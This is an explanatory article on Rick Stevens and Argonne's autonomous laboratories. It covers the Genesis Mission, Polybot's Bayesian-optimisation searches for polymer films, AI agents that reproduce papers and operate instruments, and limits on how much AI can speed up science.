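# Rick Stevens on autonomous laboratories and AI-run experiments at Argonne

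## Stevens, Argonne and the autonomous discovery programme

Rick Stevens is an American computer scientist at Argonne National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory near Chicago. He heads its directorate for computing, environment and life sciences, and he helped start its autonomous discovery programme, which combines AI, robotics and simulation to run research. In the programme's laboratories, software picks an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the result to help choose the next one.

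Stevens joined Argonne in 1982. His current staff biography, Argonne National Laboratory's *Rick Stevens*, lists him as associate laboratory director and as a professor of computer science at the University of Chicago. OpenAI gave the same titles in July 2026, when it posted his talk about AI agents, *Building the Future of AI* (2026). He has spent most of his career on very large computers and their scientific uses. According to *Decoding the Genesis Mission* (2026), the notice for another talk, he leads work on the national exascale initiative, which builds machines that do a billion billion calculations a second. He also runs a data centre for bacterial and viral genomes and a project on how radiation causes cancer. His views on robotic laboratories reflect his background in computing.

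### What makes a laboratory self-driving

Suppose someone wants to match the green of a paint chip by mixing blue, yellow and red dye. A robot arm with a pipette fills the wells of a plastic tray, and a camera reads the colour of each well.

A robot working through a list of 96 recipes overnight is plain automation. It saves labour and may be steadier than a tired student, but the result from the tenth well doesn't change what the robot does in the eleventh, because whoever wrote the list made every scientific decision in advance.

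A program can then use the camera's measurements to pick the next recipe. A common method is Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the wells measured so far. For any untried recipe *x*, the model gives a predicted mismatch with the paint chip, μ(*x*), and an uncertainty, σ(*x*). One rule is to try the recipe with the lowest value of μ(*x*) − κσ(*x*), where κ sets how much the search favours uncertain recipes. If recipe A has a predicted mismatch of 10 with an uncertainty of 1, and recipe B has a predicted mismatch of 14 with an uncertainty of 8, then with κ = 1, A scores 9 and B scores 6. The robot mixes B, even though A has the lower predicted mismatch. B might turn out to be a very good match, and if it doesn't, the model still gains data on a region where it had little.

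The program alone is only an optimiser. Together with the robot and the camera, it forms a self-driving laboratory, in which software chooses experiments, robots run them and the results guide the next choice. Researchers call this cycle a closed loop when it continues without a person choosing each step. A person still chose the dyes, the target and the way of measuring the mismatch, and the software can only adjust three proportions.

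An AI agent has more freedom in what it does. It is an AI system, usually a language model with tools, that plans and carries out several steps. Told in plain words to match the chip cheaply, it could look up pigments, conclude that none of the three dyes will do, write the robot's protocol for a fourth, and stop to recalibrate the camera. Agents and self-driving laboratories can exist separately, and many agents have no robot. "AI runs the experiments" can describe either a search over three numbers or a system that sets its own questions, so it helps to ask which arrangement someone means.

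### From the town halls to FASST

Stevens's part in the programme goes back to 2019, when he chaired four "town halls" on AI in science with Jeffrey Nichols of Oak Ridge and Katherine Yelick of Berkeley. The Argonne, Oak Ridge and Berkeley national laboratories hosted the meetings between July and October, and more than 1,000 scientists and engineers attended. Their report came out in February 2020 (insideHPC, *Argonne Publishes AI for Science Report*, 2020).

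The summary of *AI for Science* (Stevens, Nichols and Yelick, 2020) has only a couple of sentences on robotic laboratories, but they already explain why AI would create a need for them. Generative models might propose millions of materials with a wanted property, too many to make and test by hand. Synthesis and testing would therefore need robots under adaptive control, which the report's three chairs called "self-driving" laboratories.

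More workshops followed in the summer of 2022, and *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security* (Carter, Feddema and colleagues, 2023) devoted a chapter to autonomous discovery. Stevens sat on the six-member programme committee, and OLCF, the supercomputing facility at Oak Ridge, credits him with co-leading the workshops and the report. The chapter has no individual byline, so its arguments can be attributed to the national laboratories collectively but not to him personally.

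The contributors take their definition of an autonomous discovery system from a 2009 paper by Ross King and colleagues, who built a robot called Adam that generated and tested hypotheses about yeast genes. Such a system forms a hypothesis, devises an experiment to test it, physically runs the experiment, interprets the result and starts again.

Carter and colleagues base their case for building such systems on the number of possible genetic variants. For example, an engineer might want a bacterium to produce more of the amino acid threonine. One gene codes for a protein with about 100 positions, and any of 20 amino acids can fill each position, which gives 20¹⁰⁰ variants, or roughly 10¹³⁰. Including the other genes and interacting parts brings the total above 10¹⁶⁰. Carter and colleagues write that laboratories in which people make every decision cannot manage even 100,000 experiments, and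 they call automation the "only viable and practical means" of coping with so many possibilities.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the numbers. At 100,000 experiments a day, a robotic laboratory would run fewer than four billion in a century, a negligible fraction of 10¹³⁰. If anything can make a space of that size practical to search, it is a model good enough to predict which few thousand variants are worth testing, rather than speed alone. The robots matter because they supply such a model with data.

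Carter and colleagues make two other arguments, both stronger. The first is about reproducibility. In a 2016 survey, more than 70% of researchers had failed to reproduce another scientist's results, and a protocol precise enough for a robot leaves less to guesswork. The second is about waiting time. An upgrade to the Advanced Photon Source, Argonne's X-ray facility, promised beams up to 500 times brighter, so measurements that once took days or weeks would take minutes or hours. The slow step would then be a person deciding what to measure next.

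The chapter sets three "grand challenges" for the Department of Energy:

- A robot scientist that designs and improves its own protocols. An inner loop of AI analyses existing data and constructs hypotheses, and an outer loop evaluates them and selects the most promising for experiment.
- A high-throughput facility of movable "workcells", each a small group of connected instruments, which robots could assemble on demand for a particular experiment.
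- Links between the department's big instruments and supercomputers, which mostly run as separate systems, so that several of them could work on one question.

Much of what the contributors request to get there is basic infrastructure. They compare automated laboratories to the computers of the 1960s and 1970s, when each machine had its own languages and operating system, and they want open standards so that one vendor's robot can work with another's. They also want instruments that calibrate themselves and formal languages for protocols, because written protocols rely on a reader with common sense. Their models need to be calibrated too, so that the stated uncertainty matches how often they are wrong. In the dye example, the rule picks badly if σ is miscalibrated. The contributors propose two pilot projects: a network of sensors, up to continental or planetary scale, that would refocus themselves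 when something interesting happens, and an effort to design polymers and organisms that extract rare-earth elements and other critical minerals.

One difficulty they raise has no foreseeable engineering fix. A laboratory system must respond properly to failed runs, noise and "serendipitous" anomalies, which they regard as the root of much important innovation in science. If one of the dye mixtures glowed in the dark, the optimiser would record only a poor colour match and continue.

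At ISC 2024, a supercomputing conference in Germany, Stevens presented six areas from the 2022 workshops. One was "AI and robotics for autonomous discovery", which covered materials, chemistry, biology, light sources and neutron experiments. The others were inverse design, in which a model proposes a material with a desired property; fast AI substitutes for simulations; software engineering; control of complex systems such as power grids; and foundation models for scientific knowledge. AIwire's *The Future of AI in Science* (2024) reports that Stevens wanted one large, flexible model for each area instead of a small model for every dataset. He was talking about AI for science in general, and the idea would apply to robotic laboratories only if a single model could plan experiments in both chemistry and biology.

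The talk also made the case for FASST (Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology), the Department of Energy's proposal for a large programme to build scientific AI. Stevens (2024) used the same six clusters in slides on FASST that September, so by then robotic laboratories were an established part of the department's proposal.

### Aims and leadership at Argonne

Argonne's own programme is narrower and more concrete than the 2023 chapter. Argonne National Laboratory's *Autonomous Discovery*, the programme's public page, lists three goals. To "automate the laboratory" means covering benchtops with stationary robots. To "automate the scientist" means using human-like robots that move around a laboratory. Only the third goal, to "automate the scientific process", would hand judgement to AI, which would run thousands of experiments, evaluate the results, find patterns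 and determine the next steps.

Argonne has been inconsistent about how much scientific reasoning to automate. Its *About Autonomous Discovery* leaves the interpretation of data to researchers and gives the repetitive work to machines. An earlier Argonne programme page named only two aims, the laboratory and the scientist, and listed generating hypotheses as the first step to automate. That page described a group of nearly 100 scientists whose interests included antimicrobial peptides, cancer drug screening, battery materials, polymer recycling and flame-based synthesis. Argonne also worked with the University of Chicago, which taught computer science courses on autonomous laboratories.

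In 2023 Stevens led the effort with Kawtar Hafidi, who headed Argonne's physical sciences and engineering directorate. He also testified on AI at a Senate hearing that year. By 2026 the co-leaders were Ian Foster and Ilke Arslan, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Inside Argonne’s push toward autonomous scientific discovery*. Foster, a computer scientist, directs the Data Science and Learning division in Stevens's directorate and works on the robots' control software and on AI methods for the protocols. Arslan, a physicist, is deputy head of physical sciences and engineering. The programme therefore still has one leader from each of the two directorates, but both rank one level below their predecessors.

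Foster and Arslan are more cautious than the programme's slogans. Foster compares today's systems to the first computers Argonne had when he arrived 30 years ago. Arslan thinks humanoid robots carrying test tubes around a laboratory might be 10 to 15 years away, which would put the second of Argonne's three goals well into the future.

Argonne's RAPID labs, which cover materials, chemistry and biology, belong to the autonomous discovery programme. Polybot, the best known of Argonne's robotic systems, is a self-driving laboratory for electronic polymers. It belongs to the Center for Nanoscale Materials, which is outside Stevens's directorate, and Carter and colleagues list Jie Xu as Polybot's principal investigator. Credit for the discoveries made with Polybot therefore goes to Xu's team, though Stevens can fairly claim a part in the programme around it.

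### The Genesis Mission

FASST was a proposal, but the federal government did launch the Genesis Mission, which began with an executive order on 24 November 2025 and includes all 17 of the department's national laboratories. In the passage Lockwood quotes, the order calls for AI agents that test new hypotheses and automate research workflows. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne receives DOE funding to advance AI for science*, the stated goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade.

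IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* describes the mission's 26 national challenges and its shared platform of datasets, AI models, supercomputers and autonomous labs. Argonne National Laboratory's *Advancing the Genesis Mission National Challenges* lists AI-driven autonomous laboratories first among the challenges that Argonne works on. Slides from a July 2026 Argonne training course (Argonne National Laboratory, 2026) include the question of what ten-year problem a team could solve in two years with 200 people, unlimited frontier AI and "robotic experimentation at national scale".

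Burt (2026) attached a $5 billion figure to the Genesis Mission in July, in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*. The first-year cohort had reached 297 projects by October, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). In November the mission's director, Darío Gil, rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission, according to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

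In Genesis, Stevens leads the Transformational AI Models Consortium, or ModCon, which builds AI models on the department's data. He is also deputy director of the mission's technical leadership team, under Brian Spears of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (Grisham, 2026, *AI as a National Instrument for Science, Energy, and Security*). Grisham's diagram of the platform has separate agents for forming hypotheses, designing experiments and operating a self-driving laboratory. In the same slides, Grisham promises to keep "humans in control while removing workflow bottlenecks", but Carter and colleagues had identified human decisions as one of those bottlenecks, so the two aims are in tension. Other people lead the robotics projects at Argonne. Dion Antonopoulos runs Argonne's part of OPAL, which connects computer-designed proteins to laboratory tests, and Nicola Ferrier runs RoSA, which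 trains robot assistants on data from human scientists.

Stevens's public comments on Genesis have mostly been about its urgency and scale. In an interview for GovCIO Media & Research's *Inside DOE’s Genesis Mission to Power AI-Driven Science*, he compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, citing global competition and the speed of AI. He gave more detail in a talk that OpenAI posted in July 2026, where he called himself "one of the leaders of Genesis" and described trying to work out how much the mission should spend on people, machines, tokens (the units of text that language models process) and "maybe experimental labs".

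To estimate what a tenfold acceleration of the department's science would take, Stevens had AI agents reproduce published papers from its laboratories. He collected about 100,000 open papers and had the agents draw from the computational ones, which need no physical experiments. They had worked through about 200. On average they scored around 7.5 out of 10 for how much of a paper they covered and 8 for how well their results agreed with it, though an AI agent did the scoring, on a rubric the agents had written. Stevens and his colleagues are building a formula for the estimate from the tokens and computing time the agents used. The inputs he mentioned were tokens, computing and data. He gave no figure for robots or laboratory time, although he estimates that about 30,000 of the department's 40,000 scientists are experimentalists.

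## The loop from AI hypothesis to physical experiment, as Stevens describes it

Reproducing computational papers involves only the part of science that needs no laboratory. Stevens described the full cycle, in which robots test what the AI proposes, in July 2019, the month the town halls began.

### The flipped scientific method

In a keynote at PEARC19, a research computing conference in Chicago, Stevens set the goal of "end-to-end automated science", running from planning and conjecture through experiment to confirmation and analysis. HPCwire (2019) reported his example, a search for a new drug. A supercomputer simulates some cases, and researchers learn from the results and fill a library with compounds that are likely to work. The search then continues mostly in software, and robots in a laboratory test only a few compounds. Stevens suggested that the robots might be housed in general-purpose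 facilities that rent out experiments the way cloud companies rent out computing.

He called this a "flipped scientific method" because "experiments are the last resort". The order makes sense when some tests take far longer than others. Suppose a chemist has a million compounds. A trained model might score them all in a day, a supercomputer might simulate the best 10,000 in a month, and a robot might test the best 100 of those at one a day. The project would take a little over four months, while testing all million compounds on the robot would take more than 2,700 years.

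The weak point is the model's first ranking. Robots test only the compounds that the model scores highly, so if it puts the best drug in 10,001st place, nobody simulates or tests that drug and the mistake goes unnoticed. Leaving experiments until last also produces little new data, and Stevens said in the same keynote that deep learning needed too much data to be the long-term answer. He wanted AI that could learn from established theory as well as from data. A laboratory could also use some of its experiments to test compounds that the model is unsure about, much as the dye-mixing program did when it chose recipe B. Experiments would then regularly supply training data instead of being a last resort.

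### Inverse design

By 2024 Stevens was describing a more direct way to find candidates, known as inverse design. In a June interview for AIwire, *Argonne’s Rick Stevens on Energy, AI, and a New Kind of Science*, he imagined asking for a material that turns purple when light shines on it. The ordinary approach is to predict or measure the colour of thousands of candidates and keep the purple ones. He said an AI that had learned the whole field deeply could start from the desired property and go straight to a material that has it.

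A search uses a model that predicts a property *y* from a structure *x*. The user runs it on each candidate in a list, so the search can only find structures already on that list. Inverse design uses a model that generates *x* from *y*, including structures that nobody has listed. This is harder because many structures might have the desired property, or none might, and the model might generate one that falls apart or that no chemist knows how to make.

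Inverse design still leaves a lot of searching to do, because a generative model may propose far more materials than anyone can make, as the 2020 town hall report expected. Two of Stevens's Argonne colleagues and a University of Chicago co-author describe a system called MOFA (Pauloski, Chard and Foster, *Agentic Discovery*, 2025). It generates designs for porous materials that could capture carbon dioxide, screens them with several simulations, and periodically retrains the generator on the results. It can identify thousands of stable structures an hour.

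Stevens and AIwire discussed a model that learned from basic quantum mechanical results and then began to form salt crystals, which nobody had told it about. Stevens replied that chemists already knew about salt crystals, and he raised the harder problem of whether such a model could predict phenomena that nobody knows about. A truly new purple material might depend on such a phenomenon.

### Science factories and the promised speed

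In 2023, when Stevens and Hafidi led the programme, Argonne aimed to make discovery 100 or 1,000 times faster. It wanted a reconfigurable facility to run thousands of experiments with little or no human intervention.

Stevens was more careful before the Senate energy committee that September. In *Testimony of Rick Stevens* (2023), he wrote that AI and robotics could raise the throughput of experiments by "many orders of magnitude". He added that this prospect was leading "some to imagine" AI-driven "science factories" that could work in many fields, from drugs for cancer and infectious diseases to new semiconductors. He gave a much smaller speed-up for discovery itself, "10 times or more", and only in some cases. He ended by saying it was quite possible that powerful AI could deliver a century of progress in 10 years.

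Higher throughput doesn't necessarily mean faster discovery. A laboratory that tests 1,000 times as many samples might still take a year to find anything useful. Stevens's "or more" allows for Argonne's larger figures, but the number he gave the senators was ten.

Science factories are also hard to reconcile with the 2019 keynote. If experiments are a last resort, there is little use for a factory that runs them. The two ideas are compatible only if robots make experiments so cheap that researchers no longer need to ration them.

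### From models to agents

In the 2019 account, AI mostly ranked candidates. The Senate testimony gave it a bigger role, with AI assistants as "planners and doers for experiments". Stevens expanded on this idea in July 2025 at the conference of the Trillion Parameter Consortium, which he helped found to build very large AI models for science. According to AIwire's *TPC 2025 Session Overview* (2025), he described the leading models as partners that could help design research questions. He also expected a wave of "embodied AI", in which models that handle language and images would control capable robots to carry out physical experiments with minimal human intervention. Argonne and its partners were sketching a platform for this, with large reasoning models on top of simulation codes, specialised models and automated laboratories.

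Stevens asked the same audience what one scientist could do with 1,000 AI agents, each with the equivalent of an IQ of 140 (BigDATAwire, *TPC25 Provides Glimpse at Future of AI-Powered Science*, 2025). He estimated that an assistant working about 100 times faster than a person would need two to four GPUs, the chips that run AI models. Providing one for each of the Department of Energy's 40,000 scientists and engineers would take 80,000 to 160,000 GPUs. The speedup applies only to the assistant's own work, so physical steps such as growing a cell culture would still take as long as they do now.

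Ian Foster described the loop in more detail at the conference. He proposed a "thought action fabric", software to coordinate agents that create hypotheses, set up experiments, run them and analyse the results. BigDATAwire also reports his view that anyone spending large sums on such systems would need controls on them.

ModCon, the Genesis consortium Stevens directs, lists a "core agentic framework" among its products in the Department of Energy's *ModCon Confab26* (2026). In the talk that OpenAI posted in July 2026, Stevens described how his agents reproduce a paper. They make a plan, find or write the code, and run it on machines that include Argonne's largest supercomputers. The supplementary file for one new paper wasn't online yet, so the agent emailed the authors, who sent it a day later. The agent then couldn't reproduce one of the results. Stevens suggested that it look for a mistake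 in the paper, and after about a hundred attempts it found an error that reproduced the published figures exactly. The agents' first simulations for a combustion paper had the wrong kind of flow, and nothing ignited. They eventually got it to work by switching to another version of the code, using a couple of hundred hours of GPU time.

This is a real loop of guessing, testing and revising, but every test is a computation. An agent that makes a hundred wrong guesses about a paper's error uses only computing time, while a robot making as many wrong guesses about a synthesis would use up reagents and perhaps days of instrument time. The agents also had a published answer to aim at. Stevens guesses that original work with open-ended simulation would take 10 to 30 times the effort, though he said that nobody really knows. Between 2019 and 2026, the AI in his account went from ranking candidates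 to planning and running whole projects, but his practical evidence still came from computing.

### The case for a large speed-up

The argument behind these plans, put as plainly as possible, is:

1. Human endurance limits bench work.
2. The candidates far outnumber what people can test.
3. AI can choose well which candidates to test.
4. Robots can carry out the tests.
5. Discovery can therefore go much faster.

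A robot that never stops works only about four times as many hours as one person, since a week has 168 hours and a working week about 40. Any larger gain has to come from faster instruments or from many of them working in parallel. Robots do run experiments around the clock, in fields from battery chemistry to cancer therapy, but they still need people to fix them, as the title of Sisson's *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (2026) suggests. The next section covers measurements of how well Argonne's own robots perform.

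The number of candidates is a better reason to want AI. Argonne's Casey Stone has said that testing every sequence of peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, would take about 31,000 years at one a minute. That implies roughly 16 billion sequences. Testing them all would take 310 years with a 100-fold speed-up and 31 years with a 1,000-fold speed-up, so even the faster laboratory could test only about one in 31 sequences within a year.

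As with the threonine variants, the case depends mostly on how well the AI chooses what to skip. Suppose one sequence in 10 million would make a useful drug. A laboratory that picks at random and tests one a minute would expect to find one about every 19 years. It would find about 53 a year if its robots worked 1,000 times faster, or if it kept the same speed but used a model whose picks were 1,000 times likelier than random ones to be useful. The model may be a lot cheaper than the faster robots.

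The one-a-minute rate assumes each peptide needs its own test. Biologists can already screen billions at once using pooled methods such as phage display, in which viruses carry the peptides on their surfaces. These methods mainly show which peptides stick to a target, so they don't solve the problem for other properties.

### How well AI chooses

Picking the next sample in a search that people have defined is a narrow job, and AI seems to be getting better at it quickly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models fixed research problems and measured how efficiently they designed experiments and learned from the results. A model that reached the best human expert's score with half the computing counted as twice as good. On this measure, the leading models' performance has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The study used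 only eight tasks, all in AI research, where an experiment means running code.

Hypotheses in chemistry and biology take longer to test than those in mathematics, and the results are less clear. Software can check a proposed mathematical solution with very little computation, so an AI can generate huge numbers of them and keep what works. A biomedical test is slow, costly and only partly informative, as Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*. That is a reason for caution about Stevens's 2025 keynote, which used AI's gold-level scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad to show how fast the models were advancing. Zitnik finds that the full loop, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, is "still often anecdotal" in biomedicine. Stevens's planners and doers would go further than the arrangement Zitnik proposes, in which scientists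 choose which experiments to pursue and AI keeps checking the hypotheses against the results.

AI does worse at the broader judgement of which ideas deserve a laboratory's time. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between pairs of research proposals on AI safety that experienced researchers had scored. They kept 92 pairs on which the researchers were confident and the scores were well apart. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while they estimated that another human researcher would agree 77% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and with so few pairs the margin of error is about ten points either way, so even the best model's result was hard to distinguish from guessing.

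In the same test, Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, though both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. This skill doesn't seem to improve automatically as models get better in general.

One small test is limited evidence, though, and the human standard is also unreliable. Before the researchers in the study by Baig and colleagues discussed the proposals, their preferences agreed only 53% of the time. Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, on pairs of proposals that answered different questions. And proposals about AI safety are very different from proposals for a new polymer.

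Other evidence points the same way, however. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals, based on the literature up to 2025, with papers that human researchers then published in 2026. In blinded reviews by experts, the AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. The proposals that no human paper resembled did worst, which counts against the hope that AI will spot good directions people have overlooked. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, Maier (2026) describes a twelve-week trial in which AI agents wrote 936 studies, and similarly concludes that the agents were reliable checkers when they ran the code but had few new ideas.

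This is less damaging for a self-driving laboratory than it sounds, because a person can choose the target and leave the AI to search for it, as in the peptide example. It is more of a problem for the 2019 goal of automating everything from planning to confirmation.

### What the manual steps cost

Suppose AI chooses perfectly and the robots never fail. The total gain still depends on everything else in the project. If automation makes a fraction *f* of the work *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by

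1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and normally use it to calculate how much faster a program runs with extra processors. A 50-week project might involve 40 weeks at the bench and 10 weeks of deciding what to do, ordering materials, checking results and writing up. Robots that work 1,000 times faster would cut the 40 weeks to under seven hours, but the project would still take just over 10 weeks, making it only about five times faster.

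| Share of the original time that stays manual | Total speed-up if the rest goes 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 1% | 91 |
| 0.1% | 500 |

Stevens's tenfold estimate roughly matches the speedup a laboratory would get if a tenth of the work stayed manual. A 1,000-fold speedup would require people and robots together to finish the 50-week project in a little over eight hours.

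Pauloski and colleagues make the same point about MOFA. It screens materials far faster than anyone could make them, but people still read the literature, improve the simulations, synthesise the materials and pass results from one step to the next, so most of the benefit is lost. They propose using agents at every stage, from setting objectives to publishing. Argonne researchers have since automated another part of the process with agents that run a complex materials simulation from start to finish, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026).

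Pauloski and colleagues would still have scientists set long-term goals and verify findings, and they don't expect those tasks to slow discovery. That seems optimistic, because if the agents produce 1,000 times as many findings, the people who verify them will soon be the slowest part of the loop.

The formula describes a single project from start to finish. A science factory could make more discoveries a year by running 100 projects at once, without finishing any of them sooner, but it would need enough people for the manual steps of all 100. Foster said at the 2025 conference that science would run many more experiments and probably need fewer people, which could only happen if agents took over most of those steps too.

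## How Polybot and Argonne's other robotic laboratories work

Polybot has the most detailed published results of Argonne's robotic systems. Jie Xu, Henry Chan and their colleagues at the Center for Nanoscale Materials use it to make thin films of electronic polymers, plastics that conduct electricity and could be used in wearable sensors, printed circuits and batteries. A small change in solvent, speed or temperature can leave holes in a film or spoil its conductivity, so finding a good recipe may take years. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne’s self-driving lab accelerates the discovery process for materials with multiple applications*, laboratories like Polybot could cut that to months and reduce the cost of a complex project from millions of dollars to thousands.

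### One cycle of Polybot

Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous platform for solution processing of electronic polymers*, used Polybot on the well-known material PEDOT:PSS. The PEDOT carries the current, and the PSS, an insulator, keeps the PEDOT dispersed in water. The researchers wanted films that conduct well and have few gaps.

The robot adds small amounts of two liquids, DMSO and ethylene glycol, to a millilitre of polymer solution and stirs it for a minute. It drops some of the mixture on a two-centimetre square of silicon and spreads it into a film with a blade, at a speed and temperature chosen by the software. A camera photographs the film, and a program estimates from the colours how much of the square the film covers. After a minute on a hot plate, the film goes back under the blade for a wash with a second solvent, which can remove some of the insulating PSS. Instruments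 then measure the film's thickness and its conductivity at eight places.

All this takes about 15 minutes, so Polybot can make around 100 films a day. It makes each recipe two to four times, and the software discards measurements that fail a statistical test of consistency. This gives the model cleaner data, but it could also discard measurements of a film that came out unusually well just once, the kind of anomaly Carter and colleagues wanted robotic laboratories to detect.

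The software then updates its model and picks the next recipe by Bayesian optimisation. The rule for the dyes gave uncertain recipes a bonus. Polybot uses a different rule, called expected improvement, which is the average value of

max(0, *f* − *b*),

where *b* is the best conductivity so far and *f* is the conductivity that the new recipe might turn out to have. Suppose *b* is 1,000. The model predicts 1,020 for recipe A, with an uncertainty of 10, and 950 for recipe B, with an uncertainty of 200. Recipe A will almost certainly be slightly better than the current best, and its expected improvement is about 20. Recipe B will probably be worse, but it has a 40% chance of beating 1,000, possibly by a lot. Its expected improvement is about 57, so it ranks higher.

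Choosing A would exploit what the data already show, while choosing B would explore a region where the model's predictions are uncertain. A search can settle on a mediocre recipe if it only exploits, or waste films on recipes that are unlikely to be good if it only explores. As data accumulate and the uncertainties shrink, expected improvement tends to shift the search towards exploiting.

A highly conductive film is useless if it is full of holes, so Polybot doesn't always choose the top recipe on the list. It works down the list and accepts each recipe with a probability between 10% and 90%, depending on how much of the square the film is expected to cover. This randomness also helps the search avoid getting stuck near one good recipe.

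### What the 2025 study found

Wang and colleagues let the software vary seven things: the type and amount of additive, the speed and temperature of coating, and the solvent, speed and temperature of the wash. They limited each to a set of values, which gave 933,120 possible recipes. Making one film from each recipe would take Polybot more than 25 years.

Polybot tried 75 recipes. The first 30 were spread across the whole range to give the model data to learn from, and the algorithm chose the other 45 one at a time. With two to four films per recipe, the search needed roughly two to three days of robot time, although the team had allowed up to two weeks.

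The search produced three top recipes. The researchers adapted one of them for a larger coating machine, used glass instead of silicon, and repeated the solvent wash twice more. The resulting film had an area of 100 square centimetres, no gaps, and an average conductivity above 4,500 siemens per centimetre, which is among the highest for this material. Because the researchers made these changes after the search, that figure doesn't measure what the closed loop achieved alone.

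The team used Polybot to find a better way to process a polymer bought from a supplier, not to discover a new material. Wang and colleagues write that the conductivity "may not be groundbreaking" and that the achievement is the efficiency of the search. That efficiency is hard to judge because no chemist worked on the same problem with the same number of tries. The researchers did make one useful check outside the loop. The data suggested that DMSO causes defects, and many defects appeared when they added it to a film on the larger machine.

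In Argonne National Laboratory's *Self-driving lab transforms materials discovery*, Xu says that Polybot "operates on its own". This fairly describes the 45 choices in the middle of the project, but people chose the polymer, set the limits of the search, prepared the supplies, scaled up the recipe and used microscopes and X-rays to work out why it was good. Xu said that a next step was to discover new materials.

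A later project comes closer to that, and to the purple material Stevens imagined. *Autonomous Synthesis and Inverse Design of Electronic Polymers* (2025) describes a system that makes electrochromic polymers, which change colour with voltage, to meet a preset target. The software can change the polymer itself as well as how it is processed. It still searches within one class of materials, which is a much smaller task than learning a whole field of science and going straight to the answer.

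### An adviser for the algorithm

A model that works well at the start of a search may do worse later. To address this, Dai, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive AI decision interface for autonomous electronic material discovery*, added a second program, the AI adviser, to monitor the model. They used a known polymer that conducts both ions and electrons, and scored each film by how easily charge moves through it multiplied by how much charge it can store. Polybot had to build a working transistor from every film to get this score.

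Polybot could vary four settings: the concentration of the solution, the coating temperature, the coating speed and the width of tiny grooves in the surface underneath. These allowed 4,320 combinations. Polybot started with 21 recipes spread across that range, then used a Gaussian process, the same type of model as in the earlier study. Scores rose over the next 12 trials, but later trials brought little or no improvement.

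After each result, the adviser checks the trend, retrains several competing models to see which predicts best, and estimates how much each setting matters. Scientists follow its findings on a live stream and can step in at any time. If performance declines, the adviser prompts them to decide whether to change strategy, as Xu explains in the University of Chicago's *‘AI advisor’ helps scientists steer autonomous labs*.

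In this case, the AI adviser recommended a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, and identified coating speed as the most important setting. The scientists switched models and widened the range of speeds, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *"AI adviser" accelerates robotic design of advanced electronic materials*. About 20 trials later, Polybot reached its best score of 1,275. The other scores in this table follow from the percentages that Dai and colleagues give.

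| Film | Score (F cm⁻¹ V⁻¹ s⁻¹) |
|---|---|
| Made by spin-coating, the usual method | about 510 |
| Best of the 21 starting recipes | about 850 |
| Best with the first model | about 980 |
| Best after the change of strategy | 1,275 |

The headline gain of 150% is over spin-coating, and much of it has little to do with AI. Before the model had learned anything, the best starting recipe was about two-thirds better than spin-coating, presumably because Polybot's coating method suits this polymer. The AI-guided search then improved on that recipe by 50%, of which the change of strategy accounts for the last 30%.

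As a control for that last step, Dai and colleagues also ran the old model in the revised search space, and its scores kept falling. This suggests that widening the range of speeds wouldn't have been enough without changing the model. But this was only one campaign with one switch, and falling scores aren't always a bad sign when a search deliberately tries uncertain recipes.

The study took 64 trials. After the robot had finished, the researchers measured ten representative samples themselves and found that the polymer, a known material, crystallises in two forms, which nobody had reported before.

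The adviser also changes Polybot's purpose. Argonne National Laboratory describes that purpose as discovery with "little to no human intervention", but Dai and colleagues argue that people still make better decisions than algorithms when data are scarce. They hope automated systems will eventually learn to adapt as people do.

### Agents at the controls

Polybot's optimiser chooses settings for a procedure that people have already programmed. In *Operating advanced scientific instruments with AI agents that learn on the job*, Vriza, Prince and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents built on language models could write the instructions themselves. They connected the agents to an X-ray microscope at the Advanced Photon Source and to a robotic station that makes thin films. One agent writes code, another checks it, and a third runs it and asks the scientist for feedback. The system stores any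 useful explanation the scientist gives and retrieves it for similar tasks.

The X-ray tests had three levels of difficulty, with four attempts at each. In the easiest, the agents had to work out the start and end positions for scanning an area of a given size. In the hardest, they had to compare two images and move the beam to a bright particle that stood apart from the others. Of the models tested, only OpenAI's o3 did this reliably. Feedback from scientists helped the agents write correct commands but did little to improve how they read images. Even o3 sometimes invented code, which the checking agent helped catch. These models are now more than a year out of date, so the scores are a poor guide to what current agents could do with the same instruments.

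Argonne's simulation agents work only on computers and do not direct robots. Those in *Multi-agentic AI framework for end-to-end atomistic simulations* (2026) build a virtual arrangement of atoms, search the web for a suitable description of the forces between them, run the simulation and analyse it. They make an expert's tools available to beginners, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *AI Agents Assisted End-to-End Materials Simulations*. Someone still has to test their predictions in a laboratory.

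### Modules, carts and a colour test

A science factory would need robots that can switch between many kinds of experiment. *Towards a Modular Architecture for Science Factories* (Vescovi, Ginsburg et al., 2023) proposes a way to build one. Stevens, Foster and Xu are among its 17 authors, who coined the term "science factory" in August 2023. A month later, Stevens told the Senate that AI was leading "some to imagine" such places, a group that included Stevens himself.

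The design is built from modules, each consisting of an instrument and a small program that accepts six standard commands. These tell the module to describe itself, perform an action, reset, list its remaining supplies, report whether it is idle, busy or in error, and carry out housekeeping. Because the commands are the same for every module, a scientist can replace one brand of pipetting robot with another without rewriting all the software around it. Several modules around a robot arm make up a workcell, and a science factory would have many workcells, with mobile robots carrying samples between them.

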